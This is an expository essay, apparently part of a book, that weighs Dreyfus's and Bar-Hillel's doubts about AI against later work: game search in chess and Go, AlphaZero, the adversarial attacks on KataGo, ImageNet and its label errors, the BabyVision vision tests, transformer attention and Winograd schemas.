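This was still more than Dreyfus had expected when he argued that a program's definition of "danger" must be either circular or crude. Deep Blue's score for king safety was an approximate, non-circular definition of danger, written in advance. Where the definition was wrong, a search of at least 12 moves often went far enough to show whether the king escaped.

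### Learned judgement in Go

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote that "the ideas that work for chess are inadequate for go", in a passage quoted by *Alpha Beta*, a reference page for chess programmers. One obstacle was the number of legal moves. To look 14 moves ahead in Go, even with ideal pruning, a program has to examine 250⁷ positions, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. To do this in three minutes per move, a computer would need to be 1.7 million times faster than the one in the example.

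The more serious obstacle was that nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go. In chess, adding up the values of each side's pieces gives a useful first estimate of who is ahead. In Go every stone is worth the same, and the value of a position depends on whether groups of stones can avoid capture and how much territory they will surround, which may not be settled until many moves later. Alpha-beta search had produced superhuman programs for chess, checkers and Othello, but had not been effective in Go.

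Programmers first got around this with more calculation. The program plays many simulated games, called rollouts, from a given position to the end, using quick, partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. Monte Carlo tree search uses the results to decide which branches to explore next, favouring moves that have done well. With help from simple learned patterns, the method brought Go programs to strong amateur level. One of the best, Pachi, ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

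AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, so the search has fewer moves to consider. The value network estimates which side will win, so the search doesn't have to look as far ahead.

DeepMind's researchers trained the networks in stages:

1. They trained a policy network to predict the moves of expert players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On games it had not seen before, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.
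2. They had this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its weights to make the moves of the winning side more likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They generated 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved network had played against itself, and trained the value network to predict the winner. (When they had used many positions from the same game, the network memorised the results and did badly on new games.)

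During a game, AlphaGo repeatedly follows a path down the tree, choosing the move with the highest *Q* + *u* at each position. *Q* is the move's average result in the search so far, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P* ÷ (1 + *N*), where *P* is the move's probability from the policy network and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore favors moves with a high probability at first, and gradually relies more on their average results. At the end of the path, AlphaGo scores the new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.

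The networks replaced much of the calculation. Without any search, the policy network beat Pachi in 85% of games. The value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts that used the strong policy network, with 15,000 times less computation. In October 2015 the full program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

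AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned without human games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) describes how one algorithm learned all three games from only the rules, starting with random play. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess.) A single network learned to predict both the result of each game and the moves that its own tree search selected. As the network improved, the search became stronger and supplied better moves for the network to learn from.

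The researchers tested AlphaZero at chess against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship with alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. A preliminary version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gave 80,000 and 70 million. In 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

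These figures count positions, so they do not mean that AlphaZero did a thousand times less calculation. A large neural network needs several orders of magnitude more arithmetic to assess a position than a hand-written evaluation function does. AlphaZero also ran on four specialised chips in addition to the same number of ordinary processor cores as Stockfish. The comparison shows that AlphaZero was far better at choosing which positions to examine, but it does not show which program did more arithmetic.

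### Zeroing in, or brute force during training

Before any search, AlphaZero's network picks out a few promising moves from the whole board, without being given a list of things to look for. This is much like the noticing that Dreyfus called zeroing in. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler in *AlphaZero*. He observed that traditional engines "can drift" in positions with no solution they can calculate, and thought AlphaZero was at its best in those positions, where a human player would need intuition.

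AlphaZero's training also counts against Dreyfus's view that a learner must be able to tell what is essential from the start. AlphaZero started with random weights and could not tell a good move from a bad one. It learned the difference by trial, and its only feedback was the result of each game under the rules.

There are two reasons not to call this zeroing in. One is that AlphaZero still searches much more than a person. According to DeepMind, a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best traditional engines tens of millions. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters, including VentureBeat, that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions. Even so, by ratio, AlphaZero is closer to the grandmaster than to the engines.

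The other reason is the amount of calculation used in training. To generate the practice games, DeepMind ran 5,000 specialised chips for about nine hours in chess and 13 days in Go. A single chip would have needed about five years for chess and 178 years for Go. Since AlphaZero chose its moves in those games by tree search, the trained network's quick evaluations in effect summarise a vast amount of earlier searching. A sceptic can reasonably say that DeepMind moved the brute force from the match to the training.

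AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion in total. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so the training could not have been an exhaustive search. Nearly all the positions in the middle of a game are new to AlphaZero, and it has to evaluate them by their resemblance to others. This is pattern recognition, however much training it required. The amount of training matters for a different question, which is how many examples a machine needs in order to learn.

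Dreyfus was therefore right that Go required something like zeroing in, but wrong that a digital computer could not acquire it. His claim about everyday life is harder to test this way. Go has exact rules, so a program can generate as many practice games as the computing budget allows, and every game ends with an undisputed winner.

### Hidden gaps in superhuman programs

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, could beat every human player, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that it failed to recognise some things that human players recognise. KataGo learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and its training used less than 14% of the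 computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimated made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 72% of games against a nearly identical version of KataGo that searched 10 million positions per move.

Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring, and so lost a large part of the board at once. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

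The experiment supports the claim that KataGo's judgement is excellent in the positions that arise when strong players face each other and unreliable in some that they would rarely reach. It does not show that KataGo never really understood Go. Human champions might also have exploitable habits, but nobody has trained an opponent for millions of games against a frozen copy of one to find out. Still, unlike KataGo, a human novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation.

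KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022 they started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries:

| Defence | Result against a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | Adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, using a different trick |
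| The same, version of May 2024 | Adversary won 56% at 65,536 positions per move, using a larger ring |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries | Final adversary won 42% at 65,536 positions per move; a separately trained one won 81% at 512 |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | Ring attacks still worked |

The defended programs learned to beat the adversaries they had trained against, but changing the size of the ring or the group inside it was often enough to fool them again. People find these variations no harder to deal with. According to Tseng and colleagues, the programs failed to learn the general idea of a ring even when their training contained many examples in which a ring decided the game.

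The tests change one thing at a time, which helps to locate the cause. More search reduced the losses but did not end them. Replacing the type of network made no decisive difference, so the original design was not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the practice method, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may learn to misjudge groups in a way that neither side ever exposes. If they are right, the limit is temporary, but researchers' fixes so far have not removed it.

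The results mean that a high score doesn't settle whether computers are weak at recognising patterns, as premise 1 claims. KataGo's search usually makes up for mistakes in its recognition, and ordinary opponents give it few chances to make them. Its record against professionals alone would give no reason to suspect this weakness.

### Where calculation can replace judgement

The history of chess and Go supports the claim in premise 3 that calculation cannot replace the weak abilities, but only under certain conditions. In chess, calculation made up for crude judgement because there were few enough moves to search deeply and people could write an evaluation function that was right most of the time. In Go, nobody could write such a function, and deep search was harder. With ideal pruning, each additional move of depth multiplies the work by about 16 in Go, compared with about 6 in chess. Rollouts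 replaced some of the missing judgement, but only enough to bring Go programs to strong amateur level.

A defender of the original argument could therefore fairly cite Go as a case in which calculation was not enough, but this doesn't support the conclusion that AI will fall short. The programs that succeeded at Go ran on digital computers and had learned the judgement that their programmers couldn't write down. If premise 3 is true of Go, then premise 1 is no longer true of it, except for gaps like the one in KataGo.

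Search requires a way to generate possible steps, a way to work out where each one leads, and a test of whether the result is good. Outside games, only some problems provide all three. A program looking for a mathematical proof has them, since it can check every step exactly, although the number of possible steps is enormous. A program that has to decide what a host means by "come early" has no rules for generating the possible meanings and no final score to check its guess against. It needs another source of judgement before search can help.

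## Pattern recognition

A Go program starts with an exact description of the board, in which every point is black, white or empty. A program that reads handwriting or sorts photographs has no such description, and for decades machines did both tasks badly. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who surveyed the field in 1960, thought the main reason was that "no current program can generate test features of its own", a complaint Dreyfus quoted in 1965. A feature is a property of the input that a program uses to classify it, such as whether a letter contains a closed loop. Some programs could already learn to recognise hand-printed letters of different sizes and at different angles, but a programmer usually had to supply the features first.

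Dreyfus thought even this complaint might be too optimistic. He considered the problem partly solvable, since a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler already generated and tested its own features. But he thought the program still worked by "brute-force enumeration" and lacked the flexibility with which people recognise things. A program that learned good features should recognise patterns well if Selfridge and Neisser were right, but should still fall short if Dreyfus was.

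### Why hand-written features fail

A programmer might define a capital A as two slanting strokes that meet at the top, with a bar between them. If someone writing quickly leaves a gap at the top, the program rejects the letter. If the programmer changes the rule to allow a gap, the program starts accepting some H's. A further rule about the angle of the strokes excludes most of those H's, but also A's with nearly upright strokes. Each correction creates new mistakes because handwriting varies in more ways than the programmer can list.

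Experts of the time struggled to predict how long the problem would last. Dreyfus quoted a 1957 claim that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. He also quoted Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation, who expected in 1963 that print readers would handle only very uniform material "in the foreseeable future".

Objects in photographs are harder for a computer to recognize than letters. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point, or pixel. If someone photographs a cat and then moves the camera slightly, most of the numbers change, although the cat is the same. They change again if the cat turns its head or sits behind a chair. By the 2000s, programmers mostly used general features, such as how many edges in a small patch of the image run in each direction. A learning program then worked out how much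 each feature should count. This worked better than rules for particular objects, but people still chose the features.

### How a neural network learns features

A neural network can take the pixels themselves as input. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It then applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs, and the last layer produces a score for each category. Without the nonlinear step, each score would just be a weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers the network had.

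Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error. For example, a network with two input pixels might be trained to output 1 if the left pixel is dark (0) and the right one is bright (1), and 0 if both are bright. Its single first-layer unit has a weight *L* = 0 for the left pixel and *R* = 0.5 for the right one. The network multiplies this unit's result by a third weight, *V* = 1, to get its output.

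1. The first example is a dark pixel and a bright one. The unit computes 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the output is also 0.5. The right answer is 1, and the squared error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.
2. The computer works out how quickly the error changes as each number changes, starting from the output. This rate is called the slope. For the output it is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. For *V* it is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, because *V* multiplies the unit's result. For *R* it is −1 × *V* × the right pixel, which is −1. For *L* it is 0, because the left pixel is 0.
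3. The computer moves each weight against its slope, here by a tenth of the slope. *V* rises to 1.05, *R* rises to 0.6 and *L* stays at 0. For the same two pixels the output is now 0.63, and the error has fallen to about 0.14.
4. The second example is two bright pixels. The output is again 0.63, but this time the right answer is 0. The same calculation lowers both *L* and *R* by about 0.13, so *L* is now −0.13 and *R* is 0.47. (*V* falls to 0.97.)

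The unit has begun to subtract the left pixel from the right one. If the computer keeps alternating between the two examples, *L* approaches the negative of *R*, and the unit learns to detect edges between dark and bright, even though nobody programmed it to.

Step 2 is called backpropagation. In a network with many layers, the slope for an early weight depends on all the later weights that its effect passes through. A computer can start at the output and reuse the results from each layer, which lets it find every slope with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Testing each weight separately would take a run for every weight, and a large network has many millions of weights.

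Convolution means applying the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. If a row of pixels has the brightness values 0 0 0 1 1 1, the filter (−1, +1) gives 0 0 1 0 0, which marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so does the mark, and the network doesn't have to learn to detect the edge in its new position. Convolution also needs fewer weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a unit connected to all of them needs that many weights, while a filter covering three by three pixels in three colours needs only 27.

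Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners, and then to larger parts, such as wheels or eyes. The programmer still chooses the number and size of the filters, but the program learns what they detect through training, which Selfridge and Neisser had said no program could do.

### The ImageNet competition

The decisive test of learned features came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers had sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly competition on a part of the collection with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every team had to sort the same set of unseen photographs. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the official label was not among the program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer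 Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the winners:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program without a deep neural network | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet was a convolutional network trained on graphics processors. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where every team had the same images, its learned features gave it a lead of about ten percentage points over the runner-up, which used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2%. The other leading teams soon switched to neural networks. The organisers ended this part of the competition after 2017, when there was little error left to remove.

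In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet and claimed to have passed the human rate of 5.1%. ResNet, also from Microsoft, achieved a lower error rate later that year. The human rate comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition, and is a much weaker standard than it sounds.

The 5.1% is the error of one person, who had trained himself to recognise a large part of the 1,000 categories and could look at 13 example pictures of each one while he worked. GoogLeNet had an error of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator had an error of 12.0% on a different sample, where GoogLeNet's was 5.8%. Whether people or the program did better in 2014 therefore depends on the annotator. Among the 204 images that both annotators labelled, there were only 2.4% that both people got wrong, while GoogLeNet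 got 4.9% wrong.

Many of the human errors came from not knowing the categories. According to the organisers, an untrained person's most common mistake is to overlook a category because they don't know it exists. Few people can tell a thousand categories apart, particularly when many are breeds of dog. The test measures knowledge of the categories as well as the ability to see, and the networks had been trained on more than a million labelled examples.

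The labels are also unreliable. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of the images, annotators picked another label at least as often as the official one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all the validation images, which researchers use to compare programs. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the images had more than one valid label. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to non-experts.

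ResNet's lead over the first annotator was about 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to mean much when so many labels are doubtful. The last winners' low error is also a little suspicious. If the competition's labels were about as unreliable as those that Volkov and colleagues checked, SENet could reach 2.25% error only by including many wrong labels among its five guesses. A network can easily do this when the wrong label names a similar snake, but the low error also suggests that the networks had learned some of the habits of the people who compiled ImageNet.

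Wrong labels can make machines look worse, too. When Volkov and colleagues scored programs against the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points for networks trained on ImageNet and by 5 to 6 points for general models that handle both text and images. Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any valid label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a test of images that earlier programs got wrong, and estimates that about 36% of them have a wrong label, though part of that estimate depends on a single volunteer's judgement. Researchers who study a machine's limits by collecting its failures may therefore include many images that people mislabeled.

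None of this means that computers still have the weakness Fitts and Dreyfus described. The fall in the error rate from 28% to under 3% is much larger than bad labels could plausibly explain. The evidence supports the claim that networks match a trained person at naming the main object in an ordinary photograph, but not that they see better than people.

### Textures and tiny changes

A network can give the same answers as people for different reasons. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to assign each picture to one of 16 categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet trained on ImageNet went by shape 22% of the time and by texture the other 78%.

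The researchers then trained the same type of network on ImageNet photographs that they had repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer helped to identify the object. This network went by shape 81% of the time. Since the researchers had changed the training images and kept the network's design, most of the difference came from the data. Texture is a good guide to the category in ordinary photographs, and the original training had not penalised the network for relying on it.

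Tiny changes to an image can also mislead networks. In a 2014 paper, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They used backpropagation to work out how the error depended on each pixel, instead of on each weight. They then shifted every pixel by less than a hundredth of the brightness range in the direction that increased the error. The network labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones is similar, because in both cases an opponent searched for inputs that rarely occur in normal use.

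Dreyfus could fairly have cited both experiments as evidence that machines do not recognise things the way people do, but they are weaker evidence that machines cannot learn to do so.

### Tests of elementary vision

By 2026 most machine vision research concerned multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. These models divide a picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and process these lists together with the words of the question. They can describe photographs, read charts, and do well in college-level exams that include pictures. But researchers have found that they fail at some surprising tasks that need almost no knowledge.

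*Vision language models are blind* (2024) describes a test inspired by the ones opticians give. The researchers showed four leading models of the time simple drawings of lines and circles. In one of the seven tasks, the models had to say whether two bent lines crossed zero, one or two times, and their accuracy ranged from about 41% to 76%. The models counted circles accurately when the circles were far apart but struggled when the circles overlapped like the Olympic rings. Longer reasoning did not fix the problem.

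Chen, Xie and colleagues published a larger test in *BabyVision* (January 2026). They took their tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, and removed images that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree independently on each answer. The final test has 388 questions, and 16 adults with university degrees answered 94.1% of them correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.7% correctly, and the second best, GPT-5.2, 34.4%.

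| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar shapes apart (all tasks) | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Following lines and paths (all tasks) | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
| Judging three-dimensional structure (all tasks) | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Finding the rule in a series of patterns (all tasks) | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| Single task: counting blocks in a pile | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
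| Single task: connecting the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

The models did relatively well at finding rules, especially rules that are easy to put into words, such as "rotate the shape a quarter turn each time". They did worst at counting partly hidden blocks and at following a line through crossings. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test with college-level questions about images. Part of the contrast comes from MMMU itself, since a model in an earlier study cited by Chen and colleagues scored 42.9% on it without seeing the images.

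The comparison with children is less precise than the one with adults. Chen and colleagues gave only 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children all came from one school and had 45 minutes. Most models scored below the average 3-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the 3-year-olds but about 20 points below the 6-year-olds, a difference of about four questions.

Scores on BabyVision then rose quickly. *Kimi K3* (2026), the July announcement of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3, close to the adult score of 94.1%. But these models could write and run Python programs while they answered. A program can enlarge part of an image, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or follow a line of one colour through a tangle.

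How much of the gain came from better vision is hard to tell, because the table gives no BabyVision scores without Python. It does give both scores for ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual puzzles, and counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts:

| Model | ZeroBench without Python | ZeroBench with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
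| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |

If Python helped as much on BabyVision, the models' scores without it would still be well below those of adults. The scores also call for caution because Chen and colleagues had put the BabyVision questions online, so developers could have trained their models on them or on close imitations. Moonshot produced the table to promote its own model, although the table ranked two competitors higher, and several Moonshot employees had helped to write BabyVision. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's private test of basic visual skills, five leading models scored between 47% and 60%, but the company gave no human score for comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that models able to win gold medals in mathematics still could not reliably tell the time.

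When a model writes a program to trace a line, in one sense it isn't seeing, because it has replaced recognition with calculation, much as Deep Blue did in chess. But people use aids too, and Chen and colleagues point out that they often solve mazes and similar puzzles by drawing on the picture. The score with Python is more useful for forecasting what machines will be able to do, provided that the model has time to write and run a program, while the score without it matters more for judging whether machines still have their old weakness in perception.

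### Is the remaining weakness fundamental?

Chen and colleagues argue that the failures come from how these models are built. They believe current models translate an image into something like language before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever words can't express. They call this the verbalization bottleneck. "A red car on a road" describes a scene well enough for most purposes, but no convenient phrase gives the exact curve of a boundary.

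One example is a puzzle in which tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described its route in words, going left, then down, then along the bottom. At a crossing it switched to the wrong line, and it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. A person can follow a line by eye without describing it.

A training experiment gives this explanation some support. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 new questions of the same kinds and trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on them. The model made ten attempts at each question, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Its overall score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. The score rose much more on some tasks, such as completing a flat pattern (23.3% to 45.0%), but fell slightly on following lines and paths (10.8% to 9.6%). Chen and colleagues think the training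 mainly improved the model's reasoning in words, and that this helps least with tasks that are hard to put into words.

If they are right, more training of the same kind won't be enough, and designers will need models that keep the image available while reasoning, perhaps by sketching on it. The first results of that approach are mixed. Chen and colleagues asked three image generators to mark the answers on the pictures. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved a single maze. But Stanford HAI reports that Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 demonstrated an ability to solve mazes without being trained on them, which is a lower standard than solving them reliably.

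People who think the problem lies in training can point to the small size of the experiment, which used 1,400 examples and eight chips for about three days. ImageNet networks needed over a million images to learn their categories. Much of the data used to train multimodal models pairs pictures with captions, and captions rarely include details such as how many times two lines cross. The experiment with repainted photographs showed that changing the training images can largely remove a preference that looked built-in. Larger models also tended to do better on BabyVision. In the Qwen3-VL family, the model with 235 billion weights scored 22.2% and the one with 8 billion scored 13.1%, though the one with 4 billion did slightly better than the one with 8 billion.

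The rise in scores between January and July somewhat favours the second group, because the new models were of the same broad kind as the earlier ones and nothing published suggests that developers had removed the bottleneck. The evidence would be much stronger if the models had reached those scores without Python and on unpublished questions. Such a test would also show whether more training improves the ability to follow lines, the one skill that the small experiment failed to improve.

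The disagreement matters less for premise 2 than it seems. Chen and colleagues call for new designs, but every design they propose would run on the same digital computers. Even if they are right, the limit they describe is one of method rather than of the computer, so it is temporary in the relevant sense. Nobody in this dispute has offered a reason why a digital computer could not follow a line through a crossing, and the Python programs that trace lines pixel by pixel suggest that it can.

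Premise 1 needs narrower wording. The machines that Selfridge and Neisser surveyed were weak at pattern recognition, but computers are no longer weak at naming objects in photographs. Selfridge and Neisser's diagnosis also turned out to be better than Dreyfus's, since programs that learned their own features did recognise what earlier programs could not. Models are still weak at exact spatial tasks when they work without tools, and at inputs unlike those in training. Dreyfus had expected machines to fail first at recognising things by loose resemblance, the way people recognise a Cézanne. Multimodal models now do that fairly well but fail at counting blocks, which has exact rules and a single correct answer.

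## Ambiguity and context

Readers often need knowledge that a text doesn't contain. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, thought this put good translation beyond the reach of computers. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a short text in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The text continues, "The box was in the pen." In English a pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, but hardly any other language has one word for both, so a translator usually has to choose. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the right meaning, although readers do it automatically.

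Readers choose correctly because they know about sizes. A toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, so only the playpen can hold it. The text doesn't mention sizes, because writers assume that readers know them.

Bar-Hillel was answering the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had suggested in 1949 that enough of the surrounding words would settle an ambiguous word's meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this works for intelligent readers but argued that it fails for computers, because they lack the knowledge that readers bring. A program that uses only neighbouring words also can't distinguish "The pen was in the inkstand" from "The inkstand was in the pen", since "pen" has the same neighbouring words in both.

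When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts, because they infer most of them when they need them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than eleven, without having memorised either fact. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the right circumstances.

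He concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible for the foreseeable future, and recommended that people correct the machine's output. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that, despite all the progress in hardware, programming and linguistics, the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He also described the field as stuck unless it made "a radical change in the whole approach". Researchers eventually made that change when they stopped writing down rules and meanings and trained neural networks on text instead.

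### How attention uses context

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 for translation. A transformer interprets each word by its context, using a calculation called attention. For the word "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence, a much simplified version works like this:

1. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. Suppose "pen" starts as (2, 1), with 2 for "writing tool" and 1 for "enclosure", because the first meaning is more common.
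2. The network multiplies each word's list by three sets of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of context that helps to interpret the word. The key represents the kind of context that the word provides for others, and the value is the information it contributes.
3. To find out how relevant "box" is to "pen", the network multiplies the query of "pen" by the key of "box", number by number, and adds up the results. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (1, 1), the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.
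4. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
5. It multiplies each word's value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds this mixture to the list for "pen".

| Word | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.67 | (−1, 2) |
| in | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
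| pen | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The first number in the mixture is 0.67 × (−1) + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = −0.58, and the second is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 = 1.67. Adding these to (2, 1) gives (1.42, 2.67), so "enclosure" now has the larger number. If the sentence is instead "The ink was in the pen", and "ink" has the same key as "box" but the value (2, −1), the list becomes (3.42, 0.67) and "writing tool" still has by far the larger number.

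Real transformers represent each word with a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning that anyone can name, and they run many attention calculations side by side. In "The inkstand was in the pen", one layer can add information about the inkstand to the list for "in", so that the list represents something like "an inkstand is inside what follows". The next layer can add that information to the list for "pen". Transformers also add information about each word's position, so the lists come out differently if "inkstand" and "pen" are swapped. Between attention steps, an ordinary neural network processes each word's list separately, and both steps are repeated over dozens of layers.

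A person made up the values in this example, including the −1 and 2 that represent how the word "box" affects the meaning of "pen". A transformer gets its weights from training, usually by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text and using backpropagation to correct its errors. People write about toys in playpens and ink in pens, so a network trained on such text predicts better if it treats the two kinds of pen differently. Bar-Hillel was right that the neighbouring words are not enough without knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to compile that knowledge. A machine can extract much of it from ordinary writing.

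### Whether attention escapes Dreyfus's circle

Dreyfus argued that a computer must settle the meaning of each word before using it to settle the others, and so can never begin. A transformer can begin because it uses meanings that it hasn't settled. In the example, it treats "pen" as partly a writing tool and partly an enclosure both before and after the calculation, and either meaning can affect how it interprets the other words. When a transformer built for translation reads a sentence, each layer revises the meanings of all the words at once, so "box" and "pen" each affect how the other is interpreted.

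Most chatbots use a version in which each word draws only on itself and the words before it, so a later clue can't change an earlier word's list. But the clue's own list can combine the clue with the earlier word, and the model uses these later lists to predict what comes next.

A defender of Dreyfus might object that 1.42 is as exact as any other symbol, so the computer has still fixed the meaning, only more finely. But the number records how far the word leans towards one meaning, and it can do so exactly while the meaning remains open. Papert had made a similar point about the *x* in an equation. The circle arises only if the computer must settle the meanings of the other words before it can start on any one of them. A transformer doesn't have to, even though the chip it runs on does only discrete arithmetic.

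This shows that a digital computer can keep track of several possible meanings at once, but not that trained models do. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested this with sentences such as "John and Anna are married", which may or may not mean that they are married to each other. They had the model write 100 continuations of an unambiguous rewrite for each meaning, then measured how much less probable these continuations were after the original sentence than after the rewrite. They repeated this using, in place of the rewrite, a version of the original with one noun swapped for another, such as "library" for "school". A model passed if the drop in probability was smaller for every real meaning than for the swapped version.

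Four models passed the test on between 69% and 81% of the sentences, compared with 33% expected by chance. They therefore allowed for more than one meaning much of the time, although differences in style between the versions may have affected the scores. The most successful model, FLAN-T5, produced no correct set of rewrites when the researchers asked it to spell out the meanings. Its results look more like a crude form of Dreyfus's ambiguity tolerance than a failure to achieve it.

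### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of whether programs understand language. It uses pairs of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". The program has to identify what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

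Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain the rules that were meant to prevent shortcuts:

- The two sentences differ by only one or two words, and the change reverses the answer. Since the test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" succeeds only half the time.
- The meanings of the words must not rule out one answer. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "carcinogenic" breaks this rule, because women can't be carcinogenic.
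- Word associations must not give the answer away. A race car that passes a school bus because it was going so "fast" breaks this rule, since "race car" and "fast" often occur together.
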